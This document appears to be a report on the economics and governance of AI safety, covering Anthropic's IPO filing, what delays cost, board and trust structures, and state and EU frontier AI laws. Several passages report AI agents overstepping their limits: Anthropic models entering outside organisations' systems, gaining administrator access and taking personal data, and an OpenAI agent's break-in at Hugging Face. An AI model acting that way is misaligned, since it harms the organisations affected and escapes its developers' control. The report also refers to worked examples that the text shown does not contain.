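New models clearly matter a great deal to Anthropic's sales. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. But customers tend to switch to a new model when one appears, and many would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers that had spent $100 was spending about $900 a year later. Some of that increase must come from better models, and some from companies extending Claude to more staff and tasks.

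A new model can also disappoint customers. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of three successive versions of Opus. If the extra six weeks produce a model that people like better, Anthropic may recover some of the lost sales. It may also make up time later in training and release the model less than six weeks late.

Computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic could avoid those costs on lost sales, losing $2.5 billion of revenue would reduce its profit by about $1.1 billion. But it has already promised to pay for much of that computing, so it might save little.

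The cost could also be higher than in any row of the table if a rival used the six weeks to win large customers who never came back. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing one of them would noticeably reduce its revenue.

### Spending promised in advance

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that some of the contracts in Anthropic's first public prospectus are less binding than others. For example, Anthropic can cancel a lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice starting in 2027, whereas a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

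Anthropic told investors that it must win customers and raise revenue rapidly to meet these commitments. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895.4 billion would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. The real payments will be uneven, but the comparison shows why Anthropic can withstand a short delay much more easily than a long one. Its listing added $81 billion to the roughly $131 billion it already held, and losing $2.5 billion of revenue a quarter would use up less than 5 percent of that total each year. But if growth stopped for a year or two while the payments rose, the company could be in serious trouble.

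The pressure from these contracts is partly the company's own choice. Booking enormous amounts of computing years ahead makes every later pause more expensive, and the company's managers can then truthfully say they cannot afford to wait.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors. It did not say how much it spends on safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* cites a company blog post with figures for one week in July. Safety work used 6 percent of all computing power for AI research and development that week, and 12 percent of the portion used for work driven by AI itself. The company chose the week, and a single week can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

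Companies planning a listing usually disclose many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and disclosure gives them some protection if shareholders later sue. Anthropic's warning that delays could cost it revenue shows that managers recognise the trade-off, but not how they would resolve it. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it understates both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

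Refusing permission can also cost a company money. In February 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Government contracts brought in less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the direct loss is small, but the company warned that the dispute could put off commercial customers. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

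### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent, or $14.57, on the day Amodei announced the delay, and closed at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, puts the increase in the company's value at about $190 billion, for a total of almost $1.42 trillion. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, but a lot else was going on that day:

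- The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them.
- There were reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about the security of encryption. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped as well, with Palo Alto Networks up 10 percent and Cloudflare up 12 percent, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).
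- Investors were speculating that November's sales had beaten expectations. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions an analyst who thought that revenue could reach an annual rate of $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October.
- AI shares in general were recovering from a slump, which is the explanation in finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). Alphabet was up 6 percent during the day, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026).

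The shares had also swung between a low of $73.85 and a high of $115.10 since the listing. By the Friday before the announcement, they had already climbed 24 percent from that low. They kept rising afterwards, to about $117.50 on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*.

Even if investors had priced the delay perfectly, its effect on the share price would probably have been too small to see. Suppose all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, nothing else changed, and investors discounted future money at 10 percent a year. The company would be worth about 1.1 percent less. That is about $13 billion, or roughly a dollar a share, based on its value before that day's rise. This hypothetical case leaves out any customers lost to rivals, but an effect of about a dollar could not be picked out from the other causes of a rise of more than $14. Investors who had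 read the prospectus also already knew about most of the delay.

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for a law to slow every leading developer. Some shareholders may have liked the idea of a law that held back Anthropic's rivals, or thought that the essay made harsher regulation less likely. If so, they might have disliked a delay that affected only Anthropic.

Some evidence suggests that investors care a great deal about growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. The figures showed revenue growing much more slowly than in the previous quarter. AI shares were falling around the world at the time, so, as with the November episode,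 the wider market may explain part of the drop. Still, $500 billion is more than 35 times the loss in the invented six-week case, and a manager might well conclude that a disappointing quarter is more dangerous to the company than a postponed test.

A better study would collect many announcements of delays, subtract the same-day change in similar companies' share prices from the change in the announcing company's, and average the results. So far there have been very few such announcements, and most leading developers are either private or part of much larger companies. At Anthropic, the founders control most votes, so shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot overrule it.

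### When a failure causes the delay

Skipping a step to save time can cause delays later. Anthropic suspended hacking tests after its models reached real organisations, and it also paused some of the riskier kinds of training. Checking the internet connection beforehand would surely have taken less time than the pause did. OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in.

The organisations whose systems the models entered bore other costs. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model gained administrator access to somebody else's system, changed its settings and obtained an individual's personal data. Someone then had to find out what the model had done and repair the damage. These costs don't appear in Anthropic's accounts unless it compensates the victims. Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares a few weeks after the prospectus described the incidents, though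 some might have paid more if the incidents hadn't happened.

### Books taken without consent

Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of books without asking the authors or publishers. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, its largest known cost from a missing permission check. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

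The sum equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, and less than 0.2 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. The same sum could have ruined Anthropic in its early years, when it was collecting the books and had nothing to sell. A company that grows this quickly can pay for an old shortcut with profits or investment that the shortcut may have helped bring in. If its managers expect such growth, even a large penalty years away may not deter them much.

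Anthropic's shareholders, including those who invested long after the copying, bore the cost of the settlement. It compensated the authors and publishers it covered for some of the harm, but they never had the chance to refuse, which is the point of asking for consent. Other rights holders got nothing from it. The payment does not show whether investors influenced the decision to use pirated copies, since a research team with no outside shareholders might also have chosen to download them for free rather than negotiate with publishers for years.

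### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI, which ran a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, but in December the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, about 97 percent less, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may have been only one cause, since a young company with high computing costs and much larger competitors can fail without any scandal.

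Whoever still held Character.AI's shares probably lost nearly everything. But venture funds routinely lose their whole stake in a company, and a fund would lose no more if the harm to users were ten times larger. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors, so a family that wins its case may still receive little. Shavell's warning about injurers who cannot pay applies here, especially to small developers with few assets.

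The largest developers could pay for much bigger accidents, but not for the worst ones they describe. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, about $1.4 trillion in total on the day of the announcement. If an accident did $5 trillion of harm and wiped out the company, other people would bear more than 70 percent of the loss.

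## Ownership and board rules

A company that would bear less than a third of the harm from its worst possible accident has too little financial reason to prevent it. Changing what its directors may consider, or who can dismiss them, might give it another reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this in different ways.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic has named the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

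In the invented example from earlier, the company gained an expected $6 million by skipping a safety test, while everyone else lost an expected $30 million. The directors of an ordinary company could still run the test, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but they would have to present it as good for shareholders in the long run. The directors of a public benefit corporation can run the test even if they admit that it will cost shareholders money.

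Directors can also skip this test. The law sets no weights for the three interests, and directors who value a dollar of other people's losses at less than 20 cents would skip it. A court would probably let them, because it has to accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

Only shareholders can sue over how the board strikes this balance. They must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. Two percent of the company was worth about $19 billion at its May valuation, while $2 million bought about 18,800 shares at the closing price on 30 November. Shareholders would still have to show that the board failed a very lenient test. A person harmed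 by the model who owned no shares could not bring such a case, because directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it. The status mainly protects cautious directors from shareholders who would prefer higher profits.

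### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profit. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders and carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

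When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust could choose one of the company's five directors, and was to choose a majority in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is meant to have five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic says it designed the trust so that they have no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

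Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026. One of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the rest, even though the trust controlled most of the seats.

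The directors may also have a larger financial stake than the trustees who choose them. Before the listing, Reed Hastings, whom the trust had appointed, held a small number of shares, and a charitable fund he had set up was considering buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express. Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit.

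Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special share, so any four of the seven can decide, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). The founders' ordinary shares carry about 11 percent of the votes, so with the special share they can cast about 61 percent if all seven agree. This control could easily last for decades. It ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, which makes it slow for shareholders to replace a board.

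The trust's power has no end date, but the rules can be amended. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote before the prospectus appeared. As they understood it, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Non-founder employees get a special class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

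### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. They cannot block the release, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss him directly either. They could urge their appointees on the board to vote for a delay, and replace any who refused. The new majority could order the delay and dismiss Amodei if he ignored it.

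All this takes time, and the trustees might not learn about the problem until after the launch. Anthropic has to tell them in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but an ordinary product release may not count. The founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. Many employees care about safety, but they also own shares, and they might trust a founder they work with more than a trustee they have never met.

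Anthropic's structure is much better at protecting a cautious chief executive from investors than at protecting the public from a reckless chief executive. If Amodei wanted to delay a model that outside investors wanted released, the investors could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders. The trustees could replace most of the board with directors who favour a launch, but they have no financial reason to do so.

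### OpenAI's five days in November

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft and venture investors also pressed the board to back down. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

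The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not make employees stay. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit whose business had almost nobody to run it. Microsoft and the other investors could make the employees' threat to resign serious without having any votes. The employees also had money at stake, because they owned shares in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. Many may also have thought the board was wrong, and their threat to resign does not show which motive mattered more.

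The stated reason, a loss of confidence, does not mean the directors thought a particular model was unsafe. Helen Toner's complaint about ChatGPT's launch and the report of misstated safety approvals became public only later. Gioino says the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, but the law firm ruled that out in its review. These accounts may be compatible, because a director who catches a chief executive misreporting safety approvals might stop trusting him without believing that any product is dangerous.

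The crisis is strong evidence that staff and investors can reverse a board's decision. It is much weaker evidence that they put profit ahead of safety, because no public account shows that a particular test or release depended on whether Altman stayed.

Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman kept his job while the directors and some of the leading researchers who worried most about safety left. He may be right, but nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been under a different chief executive, or whether the company would have survived the dispute.

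After the turmoil at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, thought it could. Employees' voting shares may make a similar dispute at Anthropic less chaotic, because staff who side with the founders could vote instead of threatening to resign.

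### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In the version that took effect in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint its directors, along with the power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the conditions, which include these:

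- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
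- OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The mission-only rule goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law. In the invented example, directors who followed it could not skip the test to earn the company $6 million, however small the harm to others. But a director could still argue that an early launch serves the mission, perhaps because it keeps a careful developer ahead of a careless one. Managers might also classify a decision about testing as a product question, where the board may weigh profit. The campaign group Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule as essential. It noted that the rule covers everything the safety committee's members do in that role, so the committee could bring a disputed test under the rule by considering it.

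California can also ask a court in San Francisco to settle a dispute over the agreement, whereas at a typical public benefit corporation, a shareholder would have to bring the case. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The table compares who could stop a release at each company.

| Who could stop a release | What they could do | Who could remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
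| Anthropic's chief executive | Postpone it | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Order a delay or dismiss the chief executive | The trust, which picks most directors, and the founders, who elect the rest |
| Anthropic's trustees | Replace most of the directors | The founders and employees together |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Withhold approval or order a halt | Presumably the nonprofit's board |
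| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Replace the company's directors | No shareholder, though California could go to court over a breach |

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try to replace the chief executive in 2023 but failed. Fried has nearly the opposite worry, that the nonprofit's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023 and that a future board could badly damage the company. Both could be right, because the current directors are unlikely to use their strongest powers against Altman, but their successors might. According to Fried, Altman chose the current board, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

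### Giving a safety committee real power

If a launch needs a committee's approval, managers have to wait until the committee has looked at the model, but a committee that can only halt launches has to find out about them in time. The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly found out too late to prevent the Indian test of Bing. OpenAI's agreement with California includes an "effective approval right" over safety matters, which should help if managers bring every important release to the committee.

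The committee also needs information that managers have not filtered. OpenAI's committee chair sees what the company's directors see, so if managers keep a problem from them, he may not hear about it either. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about waiting for drugs to be approved, but both men would probably depend on staff or outside experts to judge whether a test of an AI model was any good.

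A committee with the power to refuse may rarely use it, as the British review of financial firms' software changes found. If a company published the tests it planned for each release, the tests it completed and the committee's decision, it would be easier to tell whether the committee was reviewing releases or approving them as a formality.

### Pay and protection for staff

Tying pay to safety is difficult because disasters are rare. Suppose a manager gets a $500,000 bonus for launching on time and will lose $5 million in deferred pay if the model causes a serious failure. Skipping a test to launch on time adds 2 percentage points to the chance of such a failure, so it costs the manager an expected $100,000, much less than the bonus. The company would have to put more than $25 million of the manager's pay at risk to reverse the incentive.

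Paying managers for reporting few accidents could be worse, because it would reward the kind of concealment that Cruise admitted. It would be better to reward managers for completing the planned tests and to stop paying bonuses for meeting a launch date. Managers might then plan fewer tests, so someone else should approve the plan.

Pay would have little effect on founders, because a safety bonus would have to be enormous to outweigh what a delay could cost them in share value. Each of Anthropic's founders still had about 240 million shares after the listing, worth about $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November. In the earlier hypothetical case, a six-week delay reduced the company's value by 1.1 percent, which would cost each founder about $280 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the rest would still lose about $56 million in value.

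Protecting staff who report problems probably costs a company less. Before the Hugging Face break-in, leaders at OpenAI missed the significance of what one team had seen an agent do. If the team had been able to report directly to the safety committee, someone with the power to stop the tests might have recognised the danger. Worried employees could also report to evaluators embedded in the company.

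Employees also need to know that they won't lose their jobs or shares for speaking up. Few people would risk as much as Daniel Kokotajlo did to stay free to criticise OpenAI. A company can guarantee in its employment contracts that staff keep their shares, and let departing employees speak privately to the committee. But it can write weaker contracts for future hires, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers by law too.

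### The case for keeping investors' power

A rule that stops investors from dismissing a founder protects reckless founders as well as cautious ones. Benchmark could sue to remove Travis Kalanick from Uber because it had a large stake and a real chance of winning. Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, whose votes do not depend on how many shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders could give away most of their wealth and keep control, and they would then lose less money from a bad decision than the shareholders they had outvoted.

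*Misalignment Under the Radar*, a 2024 paper, argues that unequal voting rights shield insiders from accountability. Earlier research by the same researchers found that companies with unequal votes and staggered boards returned less to shareholders than the market indexes. But low returns don't show that a company is dangerous, since a company that gave up profit to be careful might have them too.

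Meta is a more relevant case. For years it resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Those shareholders wanted more caution, and following their advice might have protected children and saved Meta money.

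Fried and Reiter think that people appointed to protect a company's mission can also do great damage. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever shares. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. The case shows how such a board can provoke a stronger owner, but not whether it would misjudge the dangers of an AI model.

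The best reply to the objection is that investors act to protect the value of their shares, as Benchmark did. They would have much less reason to stop a release that endangered only strangers, so the public loses less protection than the examples of Uber and Meta suggest. Anthropic also divides the founders' vote among seven people and gives the trust a majority of the board seats, whereas a single founder controls Meta. But this reply depends on the trust, which the founders can overrule with the employees' help and which has never had to stop a launch the founders wanted.

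Fried prefers a trust that investors can end, because the trustees will then avoid decisions that would make investors furious. That should discourage foolish decisions, but it could also discourage trustees from blocking a profitable but dangerous release, which is what they are most needed to do. A possible compromise is to let investors remove trustees by a vote that takes effect after a year. Investors could then remove an incompetent trustee, but not in time to keep a particular launch on schedule.

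## Laws, liability and insurance

Trustees and directors may choose not to stop a launch, and a company can rewrite the rules that give them the power to do so. A law applies no matter who runs the company, and it can also bind rivals. Lawmakers can require a safety step, punish companies that skip it, or make companies pay for the resulting harm.

A legal requirement to take a safety step can work even without a large penalty, because most managers would rather not break the law and an employee who objects to a launch can point to the requirement. If a company cares only about profit, the expected penalty has to exceed what it gains by skipping the step. In the invented example at the start of this report, skipping a test earned the company an expected $6 million and cost society as a whole $24 million. If regulators caught one omission in ten, the fine would have to be more than $60 million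 to make running the test more profitable than skipping it.

Even when a rule applies to every competitor, each company can gain by secretly breaking it. In the example with a close rival, skipping the test left the company $16 million better off, so the penalty would have to be much larger than that to deter this.

### Four laws on the most capable models

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The table compares all four, with model size given as the number of calculations used in training.

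| Law | Who has the main duties | Required safety work | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Follow their own published safety framework | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
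| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties generally above 10²⁵ calculations | Under the stricter duties, test models and reduce serious risks | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

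The state laws mostly require disclosure. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish how it decides which abilities are dangerous, how it assesses them and what it does about them. The developer must then follow what it has published. The law does not specify which tests to run or how long they must last, and no official has to approve a release. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o would have been legal under such a law unless the company's framework had promised a longer one.

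A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. As written, this seems to let a company drop a planned test, launch the model and justify the change up to 30 days later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of the launch, so xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report would probably be illegal in California today. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can no longer avoid a report just by saying that a model isn't at the frontier.

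New York's version is slightly more demanding than California's. Developers in New York must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate, while those in California need only describe their approach. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California.

Of the four laws, only Europe's AI Act requires testing directly. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. But it doesn't set how long the tests should take, and much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. These two duties come closer to requiring consent than the state laws do. None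 of the four laws is aimed at a missing access check like the one in Lovable's applications. European privacy law does cover weak protection of personal data, and its highest fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Only Illinois requires audits, under SB 315. The legislature passed the bill by votes of 52 to 5 and 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

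Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must list material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish the report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. These rules have some force, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A yearly audit might not find a skipped test until many months after the launch. The audit checks whether the company did what it promised, so it doesn't help if the company promised too little.

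### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in enough to pay New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, in just under eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in about 23. In the invented example, even if a fine of $1 million were certain, the company would still be $5 million better off skipping the test.

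New York's maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million before the state lowered them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Even the earlier $10 million maximum equals 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

European law limits a fine to 3 percent of the previous year's revenue, which favours a company growing as quickly as Anthropic. Its limit in 2026 would be roughly $135 million, whereas 3 percent of annual revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $2 billion. A one-in-twenty chance of a $135 million fine would still be enough to make the test in the example worthwhile. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker.

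Losing permission to operate or sell a product can cost a company much more than a fine. Cruise paid $500,000 for its false crash report, but it also lost its permits and had to take its driverless cars off California's roads. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. By the earlier rough estimates, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $4 billion in a quarter, at least 600 times New York's fine for a first violation. The American laws include no power quite like the Commission's. New York forbids large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only has to identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

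An official finding that a company broke its own safety promises might also drive away business customers. At a listed company, it could lead to lawsuits from shareholders who had relied on those promises. These risks would give companies a financial reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

All of this depends on someone discovering the lapse. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, but a regulator who reads only a summary may not notice a missing test. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share value. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring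 can also be reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met these criteria, and a skipped test that has not yet hurt anyone would not.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a test is missing. Under SB 53, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

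Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting may be too slow for a fast-moving problem. A quarterly summary of what one OpenAI team saw an agent do in late May might have reached the board only after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. California lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, so it would not help an outside tester who thought a company had allowed too little time for testing. Employees the bill doesn't cover have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules to California's, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it.

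### Making the company pay for the harm

Liability can be enforced without a regulator, because the people harmed can sue. The three state laws leave ordinary liability in place but give victims no new right to sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose a court would make the developer in the first example pay for all $2 billion of harm. Skipping the test adds 2 percentage points to the chance of failure, so it adds $40 million to the expected damages. That is more than the $12 million the company gains by skipping it, so the company runs the test.

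A start-up worth $300 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the test is only $6 million. It therefore skips the test. Any company unable to pay at least $600 million in damages would do the same, however much a court awarded. Economists call such companies judgment-proof.

Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from research on environmental damage, and notes that compulsory insurance can reduce it. A small effect works in the opposite direction, because money a company spends on care might otherwise have gone to victims. The start-up in the example has at most a 3 percent chance of losing everything, so this saves it at most 3 cents per dollar spent on testing.

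In 2025, Trout examined which AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. He asked whether each could pay $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could, several start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised about ten times the $20 billion in cash, so its ability to pay is now in doubt only for much larger disasters.

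Trout first argued that the industry's main problem was companies' inability to pay for accidents, but he later changed his mind. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they didn't pay for. He may be right about those two men, but they are unusually rich founders, so his guess is weak evidence of how a start-up with a year's money left would behave.

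### Proving that a skipped test mattered

A victim usually has to show that the company's carelessness probably caused the harm. In the example, the chance of failure is 3 percent without the test and 1 percent with it. The test would therefore have prevented two out of three failures, so a court that knew these figures should find for the victim.

Now suppose the test would only have cut the chance of an accident from 3 to 2 percent. Skipping it still causes $20 million in expected harm, more than the $16 million society gains. But only one accident in three is due to the missing test, so the company can truthfully say in each case that the accident would probably have happened anyway, and it would never have to pay. If courts apply this rule strictly, a company has no reason to run a test that prevents half of accidents or fewer.

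Real courts don't have such exact percentages, because nobody knows what the missing test would have found and the company holds most of the records. If a criminal used the model, the developer can blame the criminal, and New York's law expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A published framework may help victims, because a company that ignored its own written plan will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

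Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would be the only company liable, and its total liability would be limited. Victims would have to prove that the developer's system did the damage, but not that a test was reasonable or that skipping it caused the accident.

### How insurance could put a price on a test

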